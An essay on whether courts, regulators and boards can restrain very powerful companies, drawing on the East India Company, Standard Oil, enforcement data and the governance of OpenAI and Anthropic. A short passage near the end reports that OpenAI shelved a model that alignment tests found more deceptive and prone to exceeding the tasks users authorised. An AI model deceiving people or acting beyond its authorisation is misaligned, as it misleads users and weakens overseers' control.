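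Standard Oil complied. It had hired the best lawyers and delayed the case for years, but it could not keep running its refineries in defiance of the courts and the police. It also needed those courts to protect its own property. Existing institutions could deal with this familiar kind of power once they had better laws and officials willing to use them.

The break-up came 24 years after the Interstate Commerce Act, while Parliament took 85 years. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the people the trusts harmed could vote. The farmers, small producers and workers who complained about railroads and trusts elected the legislators who regulated those companies, while people in Bengal had no vote for Parliament.

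### Doubts about the subversion and the remedy

Much of the evidence for widespread corruption comes from campaigning journalists. John D. Rockefeller, the owner of Standard Oil, had ruined Tarbell's father, among others, which gave her a personal grievance as well as first-hand knowledge. Her account supports the outline of Lloyd's, but both writers wanted to bring the company down. We also can't infer from vivid cases such as the Erie battle what share of ordinary lawsuits companies corrupted.

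Legal historians disagree about whether courts changed the law to suit business. On the usual account, judges replaced strict liability with the negligence rule, which is easier on companies. Gary Schwartz, who studied nineteenth-century court decisions, found no such shift before the Civil War. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that their theory concerns the period after the war, when the change is clearer. Fishback and Kantor found that many employers came to support workers' compensation laws because injured workers had begun to win more often in court, which suggests that the courts were not closed to workers.

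The historian Gabriel Kolko questioned the reforms, arguing in 1965 that railroad managers wanted federal regulation because it could end the price wars that were ruining them. Glaeser and Shleifer say instead that the pressure for regulation came from the public and populist politicians. Both accounts can be partly right, since a ban on secret discounts helped small shippers as well as railroads that were tired of giving discounts to Standard Oil.

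The 1911 break-up of Standard Oil may also have mattered less than people usually assume. The economist John McGee went through the trial record in 1958 and found little evidence that Standard Oil had driven out rivals by selling below cost. By 1911, the company's share of American refining had already fallen well below its peak, because new oil fields had brought in competitors. Rockefeller and the other shareholders received stock in every successor company, so at first the same people owned all of them. The break-up is therefore weak evidence that governments can break up a company whose dominance is still growing, though it is better evidence that a giant company will obey a court when it can't resist the police.

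Some later limits on American companies did not last. During the 1930s the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's reform programme, strengthened unions, antitrust enforcement and the regulation of whole industries. Coates, in *Political Freedom and Economic Constraints*, argues that from 1970 onwards corporate leaders used politics to remove most of these constraints. Some of this went against the wishes of the regulated firms, as when truckers fought the deregulation of their industry and lost. Coates adds that large companies gained less freedom than they had hoped, because investors and hostile takeovers put new pressure on their managers. But that pressure served shareholders and did not replace the limits that had protected workers and the public.

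### A government that lost to a company

Britain eventually prevailed over the East India Company, but the company defeated the other states it faced. For more than a century it traded in India by agreement with the Mughal emperor, whom it was too weak to challenge. He ruled over 100 million people and commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalry.

The Mughal Empire began to break apart in the 1700s. Until the 1740s the East India Company's forces in India were little more than guards for its trading posts, but they grew as the rivalry between Britain and France spread there. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 company troops defeated nearly 40,000 enemy soldiers, according to the National Army Museum. The next year the Mughal emperor, whose government's permission the company had once needed to trade, granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

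The East India Company kept calling itself the Mughal emperor's loyal vassal, so the legal forms of the emperor's rule outlasted his power. But in 1769 Robert Clive, who had led the conquest of Bengal, told Parliament that the company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain combined, as ProMarket reports.

Bengal is a limited warning, because the company exploited an empire that was already collapsing, and it could draw on British money, ships and soldiers. A modern state would have to be very weak, or very dependent on a company, to be in a similar position. But the case shows that a company can gain power faster than the slow pace of Parliament's reforms would suggest.

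The people of Bengal got almost nothing from Parliament's efforts. They could not vote for the legislators who debated their treatment, and the one major trial over it ended in acquittal. Dalrymple writes that Britain went on exploiting India's economy much as before, even after the Crown took over. A powerful AI company's home government might likewise bring it under control without doing much for people in other countries.

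The lesson therefore depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Standard Oil suggests that courts can win, and Bengal that a government can lose everything. Dalrymple adds a recent Chinese example. In 2020 regulators stopped the flotation of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin, and then forced it to restructure. That was far quicker than anything Parliament managed, but it happened in a one-party state where companies have little protection from the government. The cases remembered as stories about companies are also a biased sample, because history books would probably describe a company that permanently defeated its own state as that state's government.

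Where the state won, it had stronger forces at home and controlled something the company needed. The East India Company's army was thousands of miles from London, and the company depended on the Royal Navy, the Treasury and its charter. These cases don't test whether institutions would hold against a company that needed none of these things.

### Comparing AI companies with company-states

Several writers now compare AI companies with the East India Company. The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) suggests that a company with a monopoly on AI might be the most powerful in history. It also warns that several AI companies could be hard to handle, because they would compete for power with the state as well as with one another. Dalrymple argues that the largest technology companies are already in many ways as powerful as the East India Company was at its height.

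Dalrymple's claim is hard to defend. He supports it partly by comparing Nvidia's market value with Germany's GDP, which greatly overstates the company's share of the economy. He also acknowledges that technology companies have no standing armies or conquered territory. Fair Observer describes this as the main difference, because the chartered companies' power consisted of soldiers, warships and land.

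His stronger example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In 2022 Musk declined to enable coverage near Crimea, which reportedly foiled a Ukrainian attack with naval drones. He influenced a battle without soldiers by withholding a service that an army needed. An AI company whose models ran a country's defences could do the same on a larger scale.

Marcuzzi and Terzi make the most careful comparison. They write mainly about SpaceX, which launched close to 80% of the mass sent into orbit in 2025, but they think similar forces could be at work in AI. They argue that governments depend on a dominant company and spare it because they fear falling behind a foreign rival. In 2025, when President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, Musk threatened to decommission the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space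 Station. He soon withdrew the threat, since SpaceX needed the contracts too.

Rivalry between the United States and China gives both governments a similar reason to be lenient with their AI companies. Other parts of the comparison fit AI less well. Few laws can be enforced in space, and European law barely reached the Indian Ocean, but data centres stand on land where some government can send inspectors and police. The leading AI companies are also only a few months apart, while Marcuzzi and Terzi cite an estimate that SpaceX is about ten years ahead of its competitors.

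Modern companies also lack expiring charters, the feature that helped Parliament most. The East India Company had to bargain for a new charter every twenty years. An ordinary corporation can exist indefinitely, so a legislature that wants to restrain it has to start the confrontation itself. Marcuzzi and Terzi propose using government contracts in a similar way, by attaching conditions while the company still needs the government's business. This would work less well on an AI company that earned most of its money from private customers. A government could also require expiring licences for the largest data centres or the most capable models, which would be easiest to introduce before the government depended on the company.

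Cheap automation could remove another limit that company-states faced. The English and Dutch companies struggled because they had to spend more on armies and officials as their territories grew. A company that used AI to do the work of soldiers and officials cheaply might govern at a profit where they could not. States could also use AI to grow stronger, as European states grew stronger in the nineteenth century, unless they had to buy it from the company they were trying to control.

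## Data on today's largest firms: influence, leniency and compliance

Data on thousands of ordinary companies can show whether institutions already weaken as firms grow, which a handful of historical cases can't, at least within the range of sizes that exists. In these data, firms lobby more after they merge, and large employers and political donors face fewer penalties from the US securities regulator. But wealth alone doesn't seem to protect a company, and the largest technology firms often lose in court, though they usually gain time.

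### Do mergers raise lobbying?

A merger suddenly makes a company larger, so researchers can use mergers to test whether growth leads to political spending. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) studied US firms from 1999 to 2017 in *Political Power and Market Power*. They expected lobbying to be more worthwhile after a merger because the merged firm keeps more of the gain. For example, two rivals that win a tariff on foreign goods lose part of the gain by undercutting each other, but they would keep that part if they merged.

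A merged firm will naturally lobby more than either of its parts did. To avoid counting this as an effect of the merger, the researchers added up the lobbying of firms that would later merge and compared the total before and after the merger. This method produced about 12,000 groups, most of them a single firm that never merged. The researchers also controlled for revenue and, in some versions of the analysis, for industry trends and each firm's habits in election years.

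The average merger was associated with an extra $69,000 to $74,000 of lobbying per half-year. The 95% range for the higher estimate is wide, from roughly $8,000 to $140,000. A second method, based on waves of mergers across the economy, gave estimates of $142,000 to $179,000. Merging firms were also 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to start their first in-house lobbying operation, and firms that start one rarely stop. The evidence on campaign donations was weaker.

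The increase was about $66,000 in the larger half of firms and $16,000 in the smaller half, where it could be due to chance. Large firms spend more to begin with, so their bigger dollar increase doesn't show that the proportional effect grows with size.

The main threat to these findings is that companies choose when to merge. A firm that expects a new law might merge and lobby because of it. Cowgill and colleagues found little extra lobbying in the six months before a merger, so firms were probably not just lobbying for its approval. The second method predicts mergers from the industries a firm works in, rather than relying on the firm's own decision. But deregulation and new technology can cause waves of mergers, and both could give firms a reason to lobby even if they never merged. The paper also cites a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong link between an industry's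 concentration and the concentration of its lobbying.

Even the highest estimate is only about $360,000 a year, and 84% of the groups never lobbied. We need data on enforcement to see what firms get for the money.

### Large employers and political donors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the accounts of companies listed in the United States. Heese (2014), in *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement*, examined 93,207 yearly observations of 11,400 firms between 1982 and 2012. The SEC took action over misstated accounts in 694 of those observations. Heese matched firms in the top quarter by number of employees with smaller employers that had similar assets, accounting quality and political donations, among other things. The rate of SEC action was 0.5% for the large employers and 1.3% for the matched firms.

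Heese's explanation is that voters care about jobs, and that the SEC depends on politicians for its budget and commissioners. Most of the evidence fits this explanation. The SEC was more lenient with firms that employed a large share of their district's workforce if local unemployment was high and their member of Congress sat on a committee overseeing the SEC. In presidential election years, it gave large employers extra leniency only in closely contested states with many electoral votes. Better bookkeeping doesn't explain the gap, because the large employers' accounts were worse on most measures.

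In these data, employing many people deterred SEC action, but among firms with the same number of employees, those with more assets were more likely to face it. This is a good reason to treat indispensability separately from economic power. A frontier AI company with few employees would lack the protection of a large workforce, though a government might depend on the company in other ways.

The matched comparison rests on only 152 observations with an SEC action. Assets and employment also tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Heese calculates that the result would remain marginally significant if an unmeasured trait changed a firm's odds of being a large employer by a factor of 1.55, but a trait with a stronger effect could account for the result. The data also cover only completed actions, so the result may instead reflect that large employers are harder to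 catch.

Political donations also seem to win firms leniency. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that firms with long-term connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face SEC action and paid lower penalties when they did. All the firms studied had corrected their past accounts between 1996 and 2006, so the SEC had something to look into at each of them. According to International Business Times, firms that raised their donations by $1 million over five years halved their chance of prosecution. Connected firms might also have been treated more lightly because their mistakes were more often innocent or because they hired better lawyers.

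Executives' own donations show a similar pattern. *Negation of Sanctions*, a study of executives accused of fraud, links each extra $10,000 a year in donations to a fine lower by 1.88% of annual pay. For the average executive in the sample, who earned $3.2 million, that is about $60,000. Larger donors were also less likely to face a criminal investigation. If the donations caused this leniency, they would weaken penalties on individual executives, which a company's size should affect least.

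Steel, in *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, comes closest to observing firms resist enforcement. Using records from a freedom-of-information request, Steel found that politically active firms raised their lobbying by about 32% when the SEC began investigating them. This looks like the subversion in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, although a firm may also have a fair case to make to politicians. Steel's finding makes Correia's harder to dismiss. If SEC investigations lead firms to lobby, firms that lobby should appear to face more enforcement, but Correia found that they face less.

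The best contrary evidence comes from an earlier stage of the SEC's work. When its staff have questions about a firm's accounts, they send a letter that the firm has to answer. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that political donors had a 38.5% chance of receiving a letter, against 33.7% for matched firms that didn't donate. Reviews of politically connected firms also covered more issues and involved more senior staff. A captured agency would presumably have left these firms alone.

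Influence might reach only the top of the agency. *Quid Pro Quo?* finds no evidence that connections affect whether staff open an investigation, but finds that lobbying affects whether politically appointed commissioners take action. Heese and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which staff treat political connections as a warning sign and fix problems early, so fewer cases need a penalty. If so, a low rate of enforcement would mean that the regulator was doing its job.

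### How much depends on who governs

Corporate prosecutions vary widely between administrations. Garrett (2020), in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, compared the last twenty months of the Obama administration with the first twenty months of the first Trump administration. Penalties fell from $14.15 billion to $3.4 billion, and the number of financial institutions prosecuted fell from 71 to 17. A few very large cases can shift these totals, but Garrett also documents a deliberate softening of policy.

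Garrett's data also suggest that prison is a weaker threat than it looks. From 2001 to 2018, prosecutors made 497 agreements that let an organisation avoid conviction, usually in return for payments and reforms. They charged individuals in only 134 of these cases, or 27%.

The *FY 2024 Enforcement Report* (2025) from the advocacy group Public Citizen shows a longer decline, from 1,001 federal corporate prosecutions in President Clinton's second term to 382 under President Biden. Agreements that spare a company from prosecution rose from 6 to 74 between those terms, after peaking at 182 in President Obama's second term. The recent numbers don't show a collapse. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) lists a combined 83 guilty pleas, agreements and cases that prosecutors publicly dropped in 2023, 104 in 2024 and 74 in 2025. But the money involved can fall faster than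 the number of cases. NYU Stern puts SEC settlements in the 2025 fiscal year at $808 million, the second-lowest total in its database.

None of these totals compares large firms with small ones, so they are weak evidence about the effect of size. But they show that a company with enough money to prolong a case might outlast the officials who brought it.

### European fines and how long they take

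The statistical studies mostly describe mid-sized companies, so the few largest technology firms need a separate look. Besides ordinary antitrust law, the European Union regulates these firms mainly through two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue for misusing personal data. The Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for the largest online platforms, such as requiring them to let businesses tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

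| Case | From complaint or lawsuit to decision | Fine | Did the company's conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's transfers of European data to the United States | June 2013 to May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Hardly. A new EU–US agreement made such transfers lawful two months later |
| Meta's use of personal data for advertising | May 2018 to January 2023 | €390 million | Partly. From November 2023 users could pay to avoid the ads |
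| Google's promotion of its own shopping service in Europe | November 2009 to June 2017 | €2.42 billion | Partly. Rivals could bid for places in its shopping results |
| Apple's ban on telling European users about cheaper music subscriptions | March 2019 to March 2024 | €1.84 billion | Partly. Apple allowed links but charged a commission |
| Google's search monopoly in the United States | October 2020 to September 2025 | None | The court banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share data |

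Collecting the money takes even longer. Most large American technology firms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles many of the biggest privacy cases. It imposed about €4 billion in fines from 2020 to 2025 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Under Irish law, the commission can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and companies have appealed the large ones. They may still have to pay, but a fine paid years later deters less.

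Such delays depend partly on how a country designs and staffs its regulator, not only on the company's size. The French privacy regulator fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after receiving the complaints, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine the next year. Ireland's regulator took more than four years to decide the advertising complaints against Meta, which campaigners had filed the same week as the Google complaints.

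The Digital Markets Act has been faster than antitrust law. Platforms had to comply from March 2024, and thirteen months later the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. Because the law lists forbidden conduct in advance, the Commission doesn't have to prove a monopoly and its effects each time. The fines were far below the maximum, and Apple's was about 0.15% of its yearly revenue.

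Companies have changed their conduct under this law, though usually as little as they could. Apple opened European iPhones to rival app stores in March 2024. It relaxed its rules on outside offers in June 2025, as the deadline for further penalties ran out, but added new fees and appealed against the fine. In December 2025 Meta agreed to offer European users a free choice of less personalised advertising from January 2026, more than seven years after the original complaint.

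### The American cases against Google

The US Department of Justice sued Google in October 2020 over its dominance in search. Google was paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default, and these payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Judge Mehta declined to order the sale, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, but let it keep paying for default placement. The share price of Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose by about 9% the next day, so investors had evidently feared a harsher ruling. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

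A second case concerned the software that places advertisements on websites. The government sued Google in January 2023, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that the company had illegally monopolised two of the markets involved. The government asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange. At the closing arguments that November, she was concerned about how long a forced sale would take if Google appealed. A company that can afford years of appeals gives a judge a reason to choose a milder remedy.

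American and European regulators could have blocked Google's 2008 purchase of the advertising firm DoubleClick, which brought Google much of this business, but they approved the deal. Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025), in *Google's hidden empire*, count more than 6,000 companies that Google has bought, supported or invested in. They blame regulators for paying too little attention to mergers between firms that don't compete directly. The DoubleClick decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, and Brinkema herself found that the government had not proved the purchase anticompetitive.

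### When a home government protects its companies

A regulator that acts against a foreign company may also face pressure from that company's government. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax on large technology firms' digital revenue. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before companies were due to pay about $2 billion. The firms had little to do with Canada's decision, because the threat came from a state that buys most of Canada's exports.

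The European Union has yielded less to pressure. In September 2025 its trade commissioner held up a decision against Google's advertising business, reportedly out of concern for trade talks with the United States, but the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later. Trump threatened a trade investigation in response, and in December his trade office named European companies, including Spotify and SAP, that it might restrict. People outside the Commission cannot tell whether it would have imposed larger fines without this pressure.

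These threats give a regulator more to lose from enforcement, at little expense to the company. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the company's home government is paying part of the cost of subversion. But a government that protects a company abroad may still sue it at home. The first Trump administration filed the search case against Google, and the second continued both cases and asked for break-ups. A company can rely on its government's protection only while the government sees a common interest.

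### Companies that lose, pay and comply

Very large firms have also suffered clear defeats. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid taxes from Apple. Apple placed the money in a blocked account, fought the case for eight years and lost in September 2024, and Ireland received the money. The Commission had to defeat the Irish government as well as Apple, because Ireland had opposed the order to remain attractive to such companies.

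Courts can also respond when a company obeys an order in name only. In 2021 an American judge ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other payment methods. Apple allowed this but charged a commission of up to 27% on the purchases. In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully violated her order and referred the matter to prosecutors. Apple changed its App Store rules in the United States within days while it appealed.

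Brazil went further with X, Elon Musk's social media company. The Supreme Court suspended the service in August 2024 after X refused orders to block certain accounts and no longer had a legal representative in the country. X needed access to Brazilian users, and the court could withhold it. X blocked the accounts, paid its fines and was back online in less than six weeks. Here too the home government later intervened. In July 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Brazil and sanctioned the judge in the case, citing his orders to American platforms as well as the prosecution of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro.

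Regulators sometimes lose because their case is weak. In September 2024 a European court annulled a €1.49 billion fine against Google, and in November 2025 Meta defeated American regulators' attempt to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. A court that always ruled against large companies would be as unreliable as one that never did, so counting wins and losses is a poor way to measure whether institutions work.

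On balance, today's largest firms obey final judgments, even expensive ones. Enforcement is weaker in its speed and choice of remedy, because a company can profit from illegal conduct for years before a decision and can often comply with the order by making a change that preserves most of its business.

### Extending the evidence to much larger firms

The average group in Cowgill and colleagues' data had annual revenue of about $1.3 billion. Amazon's is more than 500 times as large, and a company with far more power than Amazon would be even further outside the data. Too few giant companies exist to study statistically. Most are American technology firms that grew in the same decades, so we can't easily separate the effect of their size from that of their industry or their government.

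A good record among today's firms would also look the same whether or not institutions would fail against larger ones. In the earlier numerical example of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, regulation works perfectly on a firm with a scale of 499 and fails on one with a scale of 501. A researcher with data only on firms up to 499 would see full compliance. Real institutions would probably fail more gradually.

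The data also cover only some kinds of power: money, political influence and, through large employers, one form of indispensability. Zingales observed that the largest corporations of 2015 lacked the power to wage war or legally detain people. The data can't show how a regulator would fare against a company that commanded its own force or supplied the regulator's AI.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a growing company stops obeying expensive orders before cheap ones, so how companies respond to break-ups and bans on profitable products is more informative than how they respond to privacy notice requirements or small fines. Break-ups are the most useful test, but they also have the least data because judges have seldom ordered one for a technology giant.

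## How AI companies' own governance has held up as they grew

OpenAI and Anthropic each set up unusual internal governance when they were small, because their founders worried that a company run purely for profit would neglect safety. Both have since grown enormously, so they offer an early test of whether a company's limits on itself survive its growth. The test is incomplete because neither company could defy a court today, and limits that have held so far may still fail if the companies become more powerful.

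### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations didn't cover the cost of its research, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board kept final authority over the company. Investors could neither elect the directors nor sue them for neglecting profit, and the directors chose their own successors (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, 2024). The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive for the sake of the nonprofit's mission, even if that ruined the business.

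On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and heard of the decision only shortly before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to do so. Many also stood to lose money, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

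OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. It failed to keep him out because Microsoft and the staff could have rebuilt the company elsewhere, leaving the nonprofit in control of very little. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the directors had de jure power, while Microsoft and the staff had de facto power because they supplied the computers and the labour.

A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board found that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. A board that had published strong evidence of danger might have kept more of the staff on its side.

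The episode also complicates the idea that employees restrain a company, because here they protected its leader from the board. If AI did most of the work, employees could no longer undo a dismissal by leaving. But the board would then need a way to make sure the AI systems took orders from the new chief executive, not the old one.

### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court to protect the nonprofit's mission and assets. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The revised restructuring took effect that October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The company became a public benefit corporation,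 a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal on several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not investors' returns.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
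- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

These terms are much stricter than those OpenAI first proposed. The attorneys general could get them because OpenAI wanted their consent, and investors could have withheld billions of dollars if the restructuring had failed. Parliament had similar leverage over the East India Company whenever its charter came up for renewal. The attorneys general can still sue if OpenAI breaks the conditions, but OpenAI may not need their approval as much again.

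The overlap between the two boards is a weakness. At first, every member of the Foundation's board except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation's directors were mostly overseeing themselves. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The benefit-corporation form itself adds little protection. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warned that it would be "a fig leaf" if OpenAI gave up nonprofit control, because directors can cite the public interest while pursuing profit.

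Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to enforce its original mission through a private lawsuit. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found after two hours of deliberation that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury applied a three-year time limit and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Fortune. Musk, who had sought as much as $134 billion, said he would appeal, The Decoder (2026) reports.

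The outcome of Musk's lawsuit shows how hard it is to challenge a gradual change, but it doesn't vindicate OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI moved away from its original form over several years. Someone who sues after the first step can show little harm, but waiting until the harm is clear risks missing the deadline to sue. Musk had the money and the motive to sue because he owns a competing AI business, but his motive made it easier for OpenAI to dismiss the case as an attack by a rival.

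### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave a separate group the power to choose a growing share of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who would elect directors through a special class of stock that carries no claim on profits. The Trust was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). But a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

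Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the Trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug maker Novartis. By early October the Trust had lost that majority because one of its four board seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The vacancy left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie.

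Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 brought larger changes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* had reported that the company was asking shareholders to give its founders collective voting control. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) put Amodei's stake at only about 2%. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many other shares the company issues.

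Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders control those seats. The Trust still elects the other four, one of whom needs additional approval. Ordinary investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing, which Lichtenberg (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the group.

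Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees receive a class of stock that votes only on limited matters. If this reading is right, the Trust could resist shareholders who wanted faster profits, but not founders and staff who were united against it. The same kind of alliance defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to leave, and at Anthropic it would not need to make that threat.

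| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it chooses | All | Four of seven |
| Financial stake | About 26% in October 2025 | None |
| Main power over safety | Its safety committee can halt a release | Choosing and removing directors |
| Who chooses its members | Its existing directors | Its existing trustees |
| Main weakness | Most of its directors also sat on the company's board at first | Founders and employees may be able to overrule it |

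*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the Trust as opaque, though able to stop company decisions. The Trust had four trustees at the time of the filing: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. They could probably recognise a conflict of interest but might need outside help to judge whether a model is dangerous.

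Anthropic's trustees can at least speak in public. The company's annual report on its public purpose ends with a commentary from the Trust (Anthropic, 2026). No public dispute has yet shown whether the trustees would use their powers against management, or what would happen if they did.

Anthropic has also tried to keep its suppliers from controlling it. After Anthropic went public, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in shares without general voting rights. But Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, and it still had leverage through computing power and its ability to hire OpenAI's staff. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and some suppliers have contractual rights over its financing. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

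Anthropic's stock market listing gave outsiders a new way to challenge the company in court. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose if they hold 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million. At the closing price on November 20, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold makes a lawsuit far easier to bring. Winning one would still be hard, because the law only requires directors to balance several interests and gives them wide discretion in doing so.

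### Evaluators inside the companies

Directors and trustees rely heavily on executives for information, so both companies have recently let outsiders investigate directly. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the evaluation nonprofit METR access much like that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

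OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but the comparison is only partly right. A bank can't send its examiners away, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it, and its main power is to tell the public what it found.

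An evaluator's right to publish therefore matters more than its access to a company's offices and systems. Anthropic has no veto, so it can't suppress METR's overall judgement. But even limited redaction rights can leave readers unable to check a conclusion, as happened with METR's October assessment. Delays in publication could also become more harmful if AI progress sped up.

Competition limits how cautious a company will be on its own. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing commits it to embedded evaluators but treats other measures for slowing frontier development as worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warned in 2024 that a cautious company may lose investors and engineers to a bolder rival, and that its caution achieves little if the rival builds the dangerous system anyway. They suggest that governments reward good internal governance with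 contracts or lighter regulation, and perhaps appoint one or a few of a company's directors. They worry most that unusual governance structures will reassure regulators who ought to be watching more closely.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

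This is the clearest recent case of a leading AI company making a sacrifice to follow an internal rule. OpenAI gave up a planned release while in a close race with Anthropic, which shows that it does not always bend the rule to meet its schedule.

OpenAI gave up fairly little by not selling the model, though. It already sold GPT-6 Astra, one of the best models available, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers also dislike a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so commercial interest and safety partly aligned. A harder test would be a model that was very profitable, had no replacement on the way and endangered mainly people who were not customers. Deciding not to sell a model also doesn't by itself stop a company from using it internally, where Cotra expects the largest advantages to arise.

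### Promising to share a windfall

A company can also promise now what it will do if it becomes extremely rich. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a set share of world output. The rate would rise with profits, as in a progressive income tax.

Suppose the clause requires a company to pay nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%. World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025, so a company that earned 2% of it would have a profit of $2.36 trillion. It would owe 1% of the $1,064 billion in the second band and 20% of the $1,182 billion in the third, or about $247 billion in total.

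| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Payment | Share of profit paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $260 billion, Nvidia's recent rate | 0.2% | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| $2.36 trillion | 2% | $247 billion | 10% |
| $23.6 trillion | 20% | $8.0 trillion | 34% |

Signing such a pledge early is cheap. If a company thought it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning 2% of world output in some future year, the expected cost for that year would be only $247 million. In return, the company might reassure governments and attract staff who care about the public good.

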